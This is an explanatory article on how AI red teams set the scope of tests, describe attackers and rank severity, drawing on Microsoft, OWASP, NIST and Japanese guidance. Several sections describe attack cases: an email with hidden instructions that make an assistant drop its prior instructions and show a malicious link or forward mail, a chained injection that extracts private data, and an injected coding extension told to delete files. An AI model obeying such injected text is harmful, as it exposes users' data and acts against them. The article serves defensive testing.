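# Scope and severity in security red teaming of AI systems

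## What AI red teaming is and how it came to cover security

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find flaws before someone else does. The attackers may work for the company that built the system or be outside specialists. They look for two broad kinds of failure. The system may write something harmful, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon, or it may have a flaw that lets somebody read private data, tamper with it or take control of a machine. The term covers both, which causes much confusion about what a particular red team has tested.

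An assistant built into an email program that can read its user's inbox, summarise messages and send replies can cause both content harm and security harm. If the user asks for a vicious note to a colleague and the assistant writes one, the result is content harm, in which the text itself does the damage and the person who asked for it got what they wanted. Security harm occurs if a stranger sends the user an ordinary-looking email with instructions buried in it, and the assistant, when asked to summarise the morning's mail, follows those instructions and forwards private messages to the stranger. Nothing offensive appears on the screen and the user did nothing improper, but an outsider now has mail that they had no right to see.

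In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe their work on Microsoft's AI Red Team, including a similar case. In their version, the scammer's email causes the assistant to show the user a malicious link, and the damage depends on what the link does. It might steal data or install malware. They sort damage into the same two categories, which they call security and safety. By safety they mean illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech or material that encourages self-harm. Since "safety" has several other meanings in AI, "content harm" is a clearer name.

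### Basic terms

The *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *system* is the whole product around it, including its data, tools, permissions and ordinary software. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, the search assistant it released in February 2023, specialists first red teamed the underlying model, GPT-4. Microsoft then put the entire search experience in scope, because a product has safeguards and weak points that its model lacks. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, a web browser or code execution. The email assistant is an agent because it can send mail.

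A user's input is a *jailbreak* if it gets the model to break its own content rules. *Direct prompt injection* means typing instructions that override those of the system's developer. The two overlap, and many writers use the terms interchangeably; in both, the user is the attacker. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text as one run of text, and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, models often struggle to tell instructions from data.

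A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use to cause damage. Security specialists traditionally describe the damage by the property it destroys. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to some information can read it, and it is lost if the assistant forwards private mail to a stranger. Integrity means that only people entitled to change data, or to direct what a system does, can do so, and it is lost if hidden instructions cause the assistant to send a message in the user's name. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and it is lost if a malicious email crashes the assistant every time it opens the inbox. The vicious note to a colleague breaks none of these properties, so they are a fairly good test for telling security harm from content harm.

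The test applies to results, however, and techniques are harder to classify. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, calls it a misconception that jailbreaks serve only to get past content filters. His team has seen them help with security exploits too, such as deleting tables from a database. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that combined several techniques. The testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester who recorded only the first step could have reported an odd model response, but not the data breach that the full chain produced.

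Some failures involve no attack. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy, and the dispute ended in court. Traditional security red teams mostly imitate criminals and spies, but many AI red teams now also look for failures like this one, so they act as ordinary users as well as criminals.

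### Microsoft's team since 2018

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. Ray's 2024 feature for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, describes US Defense Department simulations in which a red team acted as the Soviets and a blue team as the United States and its allies. A few decades later, computer security specialists adopted the term for groups that break into their own organisation's systems to find vulnerabilities.

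Microsoft says it set up its AI red team in 2018, though CSO Online gives the year as 2019. Siva Kumar staffed it with cybersecurity experts, as was usual. Its early work covered traditional software vulnerabilities and *evasion attacks*, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. Siva Kumar gives the example of researchers who caused an image-recognition system to identify a panda as a gibbon. He writes that practitioners were unconcerned because they did not think the principle applied to their own products. The risk is clearer with a filter that detects fraudulent web pages, where a wrong answer lets the fraud through. CSO Online describes the team's focus in this period as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning systems. Siva Kumar told the magazine that in 2019 he would have described his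 job as imitating nation-state adversaries.

In 2019 Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a common vocabulary for AI failures, which already covered unintentional failures as well as deliberate attacks. The following year Microsoft worked with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and other partners on a matrix of attacks against machine learning. Microsoft also released Counterfit, a program that automates security tests of AI systems.

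Then the team got access to GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the attacks it had developed against classifiers failed against a large language model. "In essence, we had to start all over again," Siva Kumar writes in his column for SC Media. The range of people who might cause trouble had also grown. It now included not only professional hackers but also adults with bad intentions and no technical skill, and what his team calls a teenager with a potty mouth.

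The team's work then expanded to include content harm. Forough Poursabzi, a programme manager at Microsoft, had been leading researchers who studied whether generative models could hurt people through biased or harmful output, a question security red teams had never had to face. According to Ray, the two groups merged their efforts because they decided they would be stronger together, and the specialists who joined included a neuroscientist and a linguist. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing it for both kinds of risk. By August 2023, Microsoft was calling AI red teaming an umbrella term for probing both security and responsible AI risks.

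Red teaming changed again when developers built agents by connecting language models to databases, mailboxes and code, because a bad output could then lead to a bad action. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that agents give models higher privileges and access to outside tools, which gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful attack more damaging. In 2024, Microsoft's AI red team ran research operations to work out how to red team agents, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. A year later it was studying attacks such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for a system to remember and use later. Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that agents combine the cybersecurity risks of traditional software with all the security and safety risks of AI. Microsoft still keeps its AI red team separate from its conventional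 one, though the two work together more and more closely.

Microsoft's AI red teaming has grown quickly. From 2021 to October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45 per cent of these products were AI-powered apps and features, 24 per cent were models, 16 per cent were plugins and 15 per cent were copilots, Microsoft's word for AI assistants. So about three quarters of the products were systems rather than models alone. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, so most of the earlier total probably dates from that year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* reports more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many. These figures measure effort, so a long operation that finds nothing counts as much as one that uncovers a serious breach.

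In 2021 the team concentrated on application security, looking for flaws in the software that people use. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its operations have since increasingly probed for content harm. The team also continued its security work, testing for data theft, leaked credentials and remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine.

### Public attention after 2022

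People who learned the term through ChatGPT tend to know a different history, in which red teaming a language model meant getting it to say something awful, and people only later came to see security as part of it. There is good evidence for this history too, but it comes from research on language models and from policy.

The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes two exercises from 2022 that set the pattern for AI red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues had people write queries intended to get past a model's content filters. Models of different types resisted to different degrees, but clear failures appeared across types and sizes. Perez and colleagues automated the work by having one language model, DeepMind's Gopher, write test questions for another. They proposed that the same method could reveal bias concerning 31 protected groups. In both exercises, the researchers judged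 the model by its answers.

The collections of test prompts that followed also defined harm by what the model produces. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used ones, published between 2022 and 2024. One defines harm by which outputs people preferred, another by violations of the model's safety constraints, a third by successful jailbreaks and unsafe text, and the last by a list of categories such as violence and hate. A researcher could run every prompt in such a collection against the email assistant's model without learning whether a stranger can access the mailbox.

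Governments adopted the term while this was its most visible meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump later revoked the order. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the research and recent industry cases. They found that red teaming had become central to policy discussion and company messaging, but that its meaning was still unsettled, including how it related to the older practice in cybersecurity. They considered it a valuable "big-tent idea", but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre.

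Public red teaming focused on content first because a chatbot with no tools or private data has little to steal, which left text as most of what an outsider could attack. Siva Kumar notes that the first jailbreakers proved their methods worked by asking how to make meth or hot-wire a car. Security became a more obvious concern as companies gave the same models access to mail and files.

The account that red teaming moved from content to security fits the public and political attention that followed ChatGPT reasonably well, but it fits Microsoft's team badly. That team started with security, took on content harm when language models arrived, and then found that agents had made its security work larger and harder. Most of the evidence that security came first is from Microsoft and its employees, who may like to stress their roots in security, but outside observers describe the same order. *AI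 red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the term through cybersecurity and treats provoking bad answers as the newer, growing use. It also notes that Google describes its AI red team as "ethical hackers". *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes some red teamers who hunt for bugs and others who provoke racist or sexist output, and *Organization Matters* (2025) finds the boundaries between security testing, audits for discrimination and content moderation increasingly blurred.

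### Two decisions in every test

Because the term is so broad, a customer or a regulator learns very little from hearing "we red teamed it". Somebody has to decide the test's *scope*, meaning which components, attackers, methods and kinds of damage it includes and which it leaves out. For the email assistant, the scope might cover only the model, and then the testers will find the vicious note but miss the stolen mail. It might also include the inbox and the permission to send. Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the damage that could follow and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it, but many teams start with a list of known attacks.

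Someone also has to rank the testers' findings by *severity*, which is how serious a flaw is, judged by its consequences and usually by how easily an attacker can exploit it. At Microsoft, according to Ray, the red team passes an issue to a measurement team, which works out how much of a threat it is, and other groups then deal with it. Ranking is harder for AI than for ordinary software, partly because the two kinds of harm have no common unit. Suppose any user can get the vicious note on the first attempt, while the hidden instructions steal mail only once in fifty tries. A team with time to fix only one before release has to decide which is worse and give a reason that the product's owners will accept.

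## Deciding which parts of a system to test

Before a red team attacks anything, it has to agree on the scope with the system's owner. The scope will always leave something out, because a product that accepts ordinary language accepts an endless variety of inputs. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, advises companies in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) to choose what to emphasise by looking at the product's actual risks in the field where it is used. That is sensible, but the team still needs a way to find those risks.

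### Working back from the damage

The Microsoft team's approach is to work back from possible damage. The email assistant's owner might start with a stranger reading private mail, or a message going out in the user's name. The testers then work out how an attacker could cause each one. The assistant could send mail to a stranger. It could also leak mail by displaying an image whose web address contains text from the inbox, because the user's browser passes that address to whoever runs the image's server. Or the assistant's search function might return another employee's messages. The test should therefore cover the permission to send, the code that displays answers and the search index.

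A team can instead start with a list of known attacks and run them all. This is easier to plan, and the team learns which attacks worked, but it may not learn whether any of them matters. Microsoft's team argues that starting from the damage is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks, but admits that the damage is often hard to foresee. Testers who start from the damage have no reason to look for an outcome that nobody thought of during planning, so a list of known attacks is still useful as a check.

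The team then drops attack routes that depend on abilities the system lacks. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can use the encoding to slip an instruction past a filter. A smaller model may not understand the encoding at all. Microsoft's team calls such a model "capability constrained" and considers testing it for this attack a waste of resources. A small model with only a rudimentary knowledge of chemical weapons may likewise not need a test for weapons advice. Useful abilities can also create weaknesses. In the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. An owner who later switches to a larger model has to reconsider the earlier exclusions.

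What to test also depends on how the model connects to other software. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks planners to find out where the model's output goes and where its information comes from. If the system has no access to internal databases or the internet, an attacker is unlikely to reach those resources through it. If the model writes database queries that another program runs, the database belongs in scope, because a manipulated query might change or reveal its contents.

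The damage also depends on where people use the system. Microsoft's team gives the example of one language model in two products, a creative writing assistant and a tool that summarises patient records. An invented detail does little harm in a short story, but a doctor might act on one in a patient summary, and patient records are confidential. The same attack could work equally well on both products, but testers of the medical one have good reason to include the record store, its access rights and how doctors use the summaries.

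Microsoft's approach lets a team discard whole categories of harm that seem irrelevant, but the Japan AI Safety Institute says the planned scenarios must address toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. An owner who worried only about stolen mail would still have to consider whether the email assistant treats some people unfairly. This helps prevent a team from overlooking harms during planning, but it also leaves a small team less time for each one. For a pure security test, Microsoft's narrower approach seems the better use of time.

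A company with dozens of AI products also has to decide which to test first. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, suggests in *AI Red Teaming* that companies list every AI system they operate and rank them by autonomy, data sensitivity and potential impact. An agent that can send email would then come before a translator with no tools. OWASP also suggests that products for internal use may be less risky than public ones, though an internal assistant can have access to far more confidential material.

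### The layers of a system

After choosing a product, a team has to decide how much of it to attack. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four layers. The right-hand column below applies them to the email assistant.

| Layer | What testers examine | A question about the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network alone, including its resistance to jailbreaks and any tampering during its development | Does the model obey instructions inside a message that it was asked only to summarise? |
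| Implementation | Safeguards and information sources around the model, such as filters and retrieved documents | Does the filter stop a message that contains hidden instructions? |
| System | Ordinary software, outside suppliers and connections between components | Can the assistant open another employee's inbox? |
| Running deployment | How people, business processes and other AI systems interact with the product in use | Do users approve outgoing messages without reading them? |

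The layers overlap. For example, OWASP's checklists for the implementation, the system and the running deployment all include rate limits. The layers are therefore more useful for spotting omissions than for writing a contract, and an owner who orders a "system-level test" has to specify which components it includes.

The severity of a flaw found in one layer can depend on the next layer. In the case of the image that leaks text through its web address, testing the model can show that it will write such an address, but whether any data leaks depends on the product, which may remove unsafe addresses before it displays the answer. OWASP recommends defences at both levels and uses this flaw to illustrate the difference between a theoretical risk and an operational one.

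OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of its AI Exchange project, uses a different set of layers for agents: the model's reasoning, the tools it uses, the infrastructure and the communication between agents. It recommends testing the controls on tools without involving the model, by sending forged requests straight to the software that is supposed to check them. Suppose the email assistant's developer has written "never forward mail outside the company" in the model's instructions. An injected instruction might override that rule, but the attack still fails if the mail server blocks such mail.

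Many products search a collection of documents and pass relevant extracts to the model, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. OWASP splits these systems into five layers: taking in documents, indexing them, retrieving extracts, assembling the prompt and generating the answer. Testers should query the index directly with different users' credentials. If it returns an extract that the user has no right to see, the system has failed the test, even if the model does not reveal it. Testers should also check that a deleted document disappears from the index and from any temporary copies. According to OWASP, many failures in these systems come from faulty configuration, and testing only prompts will not catch them.

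OWASP also advises teams to test with the same model version, tools, permissions and settings as the live product, and to send attacks through the product's own interface so that its filters apply. Before attacking, testers should confirm that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

Teams should set the minimum coverage in advance and report every untested area as a finding in its own right. A customer who reads that the testers found no serious flaws will tend to assume they tested everything. If the report also states that nobody tested the connection to the mail server, the customer can decide whether to pay for another test.

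### Data exposure, tool misuse and deployment faults

Security threats to an AI product fall broadly into three classes. In data exposure, someone obtains information they have no right to see. In tool misuse, an agent's legitimate tools carry out an action that its owner or user did not authorise. A deployment fault is a weakness in the ordinary software or settings that run the product. A single attack can involve more than one class.

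At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, researchers demonstrated data exposure in Microsoft Copilot. According to OWASP, the attacks mostly exploited weak search permissions in the surrounding software rather than the model itself. Large organisations often have complicated permissions that let people open files they were never meant to see. People would normally have to know where to look for these files, but an AI assistant can find the information when they ask for it in plain language. The model is working as intended in such a case, so testers have to examine the permissions on the underlying data to find the fault.

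*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) cites Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, as an example of tool misuse. In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions into a published version of the assistant's code editor extension, telling the agent to use its ordinary tools to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the inserted code kept it from running and that customers' resources were unharmed. Because coding agents normally delete files, a test of the model's answers might not have revealed the problem. The scope would have had to include the agent's power to delete things and Amazon's process for publishing the extension.

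Microsoft's red team found a clear example of a deployment fault in an AI application that processes videos. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video and sound. The old version allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. A company's server can usually reach internal machines that are closed to the public, so an outsider who controls its requests can reach them too. An attacker could upload a malicious video file and potentially gain access to internal resources and higher privileges. The application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

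A test of the model alone would have missed this flaw, which is in the program that handles the uploaded file. The attack does not depend on anything the model writes, so it could succeed even if the model refused every hostile prompt testers sent, and retraining the model would not have prevented it. To find the flaw, somebody had to put the file-handling software in scope and know what to look for in it.

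OWASP's lists of common risks divide the threats more finely. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors announced the one for agents in December 2025, after contributions from hundreds of people. Its ten entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
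8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries in response to incidents, so the list is better for checking a plan than for discovering new attacks. Many entries describe the attacker's route rather than the damage. The list puts EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions caused an AI assistant to send out private data, under goal hijack, although the result was data exposure. A team that starts from a harm such as stolen email therefore has to look through several entries to find the ways it could happen.

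OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models. According to a summary by the vendor Unimon, the 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and also covers the disclosure of sensitive information, improper handling of the model's output, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. Neither list measures how serious a particular finding is. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, for that purpose.

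### How wide a test should be

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the scope of current red teaming is too narrow because it concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose "micro-level" red teaming of the model and "macro-level" red teaming of the whole life of the system, in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

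Some evidence supports their complaint. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional security red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system, exploiting its ordinary software or doing the preparatory work in which a team would normally set the scope. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. However, the review covers published research, and companies may not publish their most sensitive product tests. The complaint also fits academic research better than Microsoft's team, which has mostly tested whole systems.

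The case for wider tests is that attackers, as Sinha and colleagues point out, take whichever route is easiest, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the ordinary software. They add that combining secure components can produce an insecure system, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even when some of its components are not. A model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions may be tolerable in a product where it cannot read private data or send anything. The same model is dangerous in the email assistant, even though a score for the model alone would be identical in both cases.

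Wider tests are expensive, though, because the team needs people who understand machine learning and people who can break into conventional software. Sinha and colleagues found that existing tools for AI red teaming are mostly research code that ignores the software around the model. The results are also harder to reuse because each product has its own permissions and connections, whereas some results from testing a model apply to every product that uses it. OWASP recommends using the model results to choose what to test in the system. This saves effort, but it would not have led testers to FFmpeg.

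Access is often a bigger obstacle than money. Many companies rent a model from another firm and send it requests over the internet. The Japan AI Safety Institute explains that testers can then usually perform only a *black-box test*, in which they know nothing of the component's internal workings. They may get few logs, and they have difficulty checking whether the model leaks personal information because they do not know what data it was trained on. Terms of service can also prohibit attacks that overload the model. For software that the company wrote itself, the team can perform a *white-box test*, with full knowledge of the design. A product will often need both, and testers have to specify in the plan which applies to each component.

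The people who can test a model thoroughly are often different from the people who can test the finished product. The developer of a rented model cannot know what every customer will connect it to, and the customer cannot inspect its training. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in *Red teaming for Gen AI harms* that either a model's developer or a company that deploys it can lead a red team exercise. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that using a well-tested external model does not make the customer's product secure, and wants the customer to test the whole product.

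Majumdar and his co-authors are right about products that have tools or private data. A team with a small budget will usually learn more about such products by testing permissions and connections than by trying another hundred jailbreaks. The co-authors also want red teams to examine governance, incentives and whether a project should exist, which few security testers have the authority or training to judge. Companies would do better to address these questions in their general planning than to make every security test wait for the answers.

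Some wider checks also take little effort. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that teams consult a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program, and record the versions in use. For some components, a team can note that a version contains a known vulnerability without testing it further. The institute leaves it to those involved to agree in advance whether testers should show that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. Checking version numbers might well have flagged the old copy of FFmpeg without anybody attacking the server.

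### Rules of engagement

The owner and the red team record these decisions in the *rules of engagement*. According to Sinha and colleagues, conventional security teams agree on these rules before a test starts, and the rules cover the scope, the assumed attackers, the limits on what testers may do, the legal position, when the owner will fix a flaw and when the testers may publish it. Without such an agreement, testers could face legal action for doing what they thought the owner wanted, and the owner could lose data in an unapproved experiment.

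Sinha and her co-authors think AI red teams have neglected this practice, and they set out what each side owes the other:

| The system's owner | The red team |
|---|---|
| Defines the scope, the desired results, the attackers to imitate and the reports or demonstrations it needs | Contributes its experience, gives priority to the owner's goals and follows the agreed rules |
| Gives reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers through bug bounties and research exemptions | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
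| Sets a policy for disclosing flaws and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
| Decides who will coordinate disclosure with other affected parties, and keeps the team informed | Coordinates disclosure if that is its job, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

The first row gives the owner a lot of power. An owner who expects bad news about the mail server can leave it out, and the team can only advise against it. OWASP's rule about reporting untested areas is a useful check on this, since the omission would at least appear in the report.

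Legal protection is also less secure in practice than the table shows. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI companies often do not protect good-faith security research. This matters most to outsiders who test a product without a contract, because they depend on the company's public rules for protection.

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes in more detail what can go wrong during a test. Attacks on a live product can slow it down for customers or set off its alarms. If the system learns from its users, the attacks may make it permanently worse, so the parties need to discuss beforehand whether they can restore it. Testing a separate copy avoids much of this, but the copy may behave differently from the live product. The institute wants the parties to agree on when to stop, what repairs would follow, and whom to call if testers find something too urgent to wait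 for the final report. They also have to be ready for a real attack during the test, which defenders could easily mistake for part of it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its advice in September 2024. It revised the guide in March 2025, after its staff and their partners had tried the method on a system with retrieval-augmented generation. That edition was still the newest on its website in August 2026. OWASP has changed its guidance more recently. Its 2025 guide was an introductory primer, but *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* now lists a separate *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase method.

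The manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026, begins with planning and scoping, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. In this phase the team sets its objectives and the rules of engagement. Next it gathers information about the target. It does not map every point at which somebody could reach or influence the system until the third phase, when it also uses lists of known threats to turn the map into a test plan. The team may therefore discover an important component after it has signed the rules. If the email assistant turns out to share a database with the payroll system, for example, the testers need a way to ask for a wider scope, and they have to leave payroll alone until the owner agrees.

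## Describing the attacker and the path to harm

Before a test starts, the owner and the red team also have to agree on whom the testers will imitate. They set this out in a *threat model*, which states who attacks the system, with what access and skill, by what route and for what end. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars might give the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a con artist persuading an employee to open the vault might give the team personnel files. If the team tries only lockpicks and fails to get in, the bank still doesn't know whether a con artist could succeed, and it may feel safer than it is.

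The threat model also determines which results count as failures. Bad legal advice from a chatbot is a failure if the testers are playing members of the public with a legal problem, but not if they are playing thieves who want company data.

### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's red team describes attacks with a five-part scheme: system, actor, TTPs, weakness and impact. TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures, a term from conventional security. A *tactic* is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A *technique* is the method the attacker uses at that stage, such as scanning a network for open services. A *procedure* is the steps someone would follow to repeat the attack. The table applies the scheme to the scammer's email and the outdated FFmpeg program in the video application, two cases from Bullwinkel and colleagues.

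| Part | What testers record | The scammer's email | The malicious video file |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test, from end to end | An assistant that summarises a user's email | An AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who can send the user mail | A hostile user who can upload files |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the method at each stage | Indirect prompt injection | Scanning, then entry through a public-facing application, then an exploit that raises the attacker's privileges |
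| Procedure | The steps needed to repeat the attack | Hide instructions in an email and send it | Find the services in use, upload a crafted file and watch the replies for internal details |
| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Server-side request forgery |
| Impact | What happens as a result | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link | Unauthorised privileges |

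It helps to describe the technique, the weakness and the impact separately. A tester who writes only "prompt injection" names a technique but leaves the owner to guess at the damage. One attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, and a single weakness may need more than one fix. The scheme doesn't cover how often an attack works or how bad its result would be, so a team can use it to describe a flaw but needs another method to rank it.

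### How the scammer's email works

The scammer writes an ordinary-looking message containing hidden instructions for the assistant to abandon its earlier instructions and show the user a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions and includes the link in the summary. The user, who trusts the assistant and may never have opened the message, clicks the link.

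The scammer succeeds only if the message reaches the inbox, the user asks for a summary that includes it, the model follows the hidden instructions, the product displays a working link, and the user clicks it. Testers can examine each condition separately, and the owner can stop this version of the attack by preventing any one of them. For example, removing links from summaries protects the user from the link even if the model follows every hidden instruction. But that fix doesn't stop a version in which the assistant forwards the mail itself, which requires no click.

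Bullwinkel and colleagues write that designers must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and will also reveal any private information in that input. If they are right, testers learn more from checking what happens after the model follows an attacker's instructions than from proving again that it follows them.

### Users who meant no harm

The actor in Microsoft's scheme can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by imitating an average user. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving anyone's gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. In another operation, they played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond.

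Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to get harmful content than for an attacker to get the same content. This seems right. Unlike the attacker, the ordinary user didn't work to get the content or know what to expect, and most products have far more ordinary users than attackers.

Accidents can cause security harm too. An employee might ask the email assistant about the office party and receive a summary of a colleague's disciplinary hearing, which exposes private information without any attack. CSET also points out that testers who trick an assistant into mailing out secrets will not learn how likely it is to destroy a company's digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

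The vocabulary of attacks does not fit accidents well. Microsoft's team lists "defense evasion" as a tactic in its write-up of the distressed user, although a grieving person talking to a chatbot is not trying to evade anything. It still makes sense to describe the actor, the weakness and the impact in such cases, but mostly not the tactics and techniques.

### Goal, access and knowledge

"Scammer" is a vague description because it doesn't specify what the person knows or which parts of the system they can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a more exact vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

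Vassilev and colleagues base their list of attacker goals on availability, integrity and confidentiality, although they follow AI researchers in calling an attack on confidentiality a privacy attack. For generative AI they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. Most jailbreaks are misuse attacks. They list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so testers who know the technique still have to ask what the attacker wants from it.

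For generative AI, the taxonomy has four kinds of access. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the email assistant.

| Access | What the attacker can do | An attacker on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send requests to the system and read its answers | Someone who holds an account |
| Resource control | Change material that the system reads while running | Someone who can send the user mail |
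| Training data control | Insert or change examples that the model learns from | Someone who plants text on web pages that the model's developer will collect |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Someone who publishes an altered model that the assistant's developer then adopts |

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. Like tests, they can be white-box, black-box, or grey-box, which lies between the two. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say people study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

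However, an attacker can learn during an attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of developers' hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. They also describe how an attacker can develop an attack on a model with public parameters and then use it against a closed one. An owner who assumes that keeping a model secret will keep attackers ignorant may therefore be too optimistic.

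Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional security taxonomies. A team that planned its tests from their work alone would have found no entry in it for the FFmpeg flaw.

### Changing one assumption

Suppose the scammer can only send mail. In NIST's terms, they have resource control without query access. They can put text in front of the model but cannot see its answers, so stolen data is useless to them unless it leaves the company. The testers therefore concentrate on hidden instructions and on ways for data to leave, including links, images and outgoing messages. The scammer also gets little feedback. If an attempt fails, they may not know whether the mail filter caught it, the model ignored it or the user was away.

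The attacker may instead already hold an account in the same company, either as a dishonest employee or as a stranger with a stolen password. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a security adage that "real hackers don't break in, they log in." This attacker can question the assistant directly, read its answers and rephrase the questions. They don't need a hidden way to get the data out, because it appears on their own screen.

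The testers therefore log in as a junior employee and ask for the finance director's mail. They check the search permissions, try to extract the developer's instructions, and see whether anyone notices several hundred strange requests in an afternoon. They also send hidden instructions from the junior account to a colleague, since a filter for outside mail may not check internal messages.

A product can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If its developer has blocked every route out of the company but left the search permissions loose, the outsider gets nothing, but the employee can read everyone's mail. Tight permissions and a careless way of displaying images would produce the opposite result. The attacker's goal also affects what testers examine. Testers who imitate somebody trying to crash the assistant might send it enormous or malformed messages and never look at permissions.

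Assuming the attacker has more access adds work, so owners prefer to assume a weak attacker. That assumption is reasonable for a product that only its owner uses, but a company with thousands of employees has to expect that at least one will be dishonest or lose a password.

### What MITRE ATLAS contributes

Planners can easily imagine attackers who do things that no real attacker bothers with. ATLAS is meant to help them avoid this. MITRE describes it as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques observed in real attacks and in realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks, and intends the two to be used together. Microsoft's team uses both. Of its five published case studies, the four about a model's behaviour use entries from ATLAS, and the one about the video application uses entries from ATT&CK.

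Shared names for techniques let teams compare findings and check test plans for missing techniques. They also help analysts study incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, mapped the flow of the attacks, and identified the chokepoint techniques that the attackers relied on. Red teams have good reason to test such techniques early, because a defence that stops one of them may block several attack routes.

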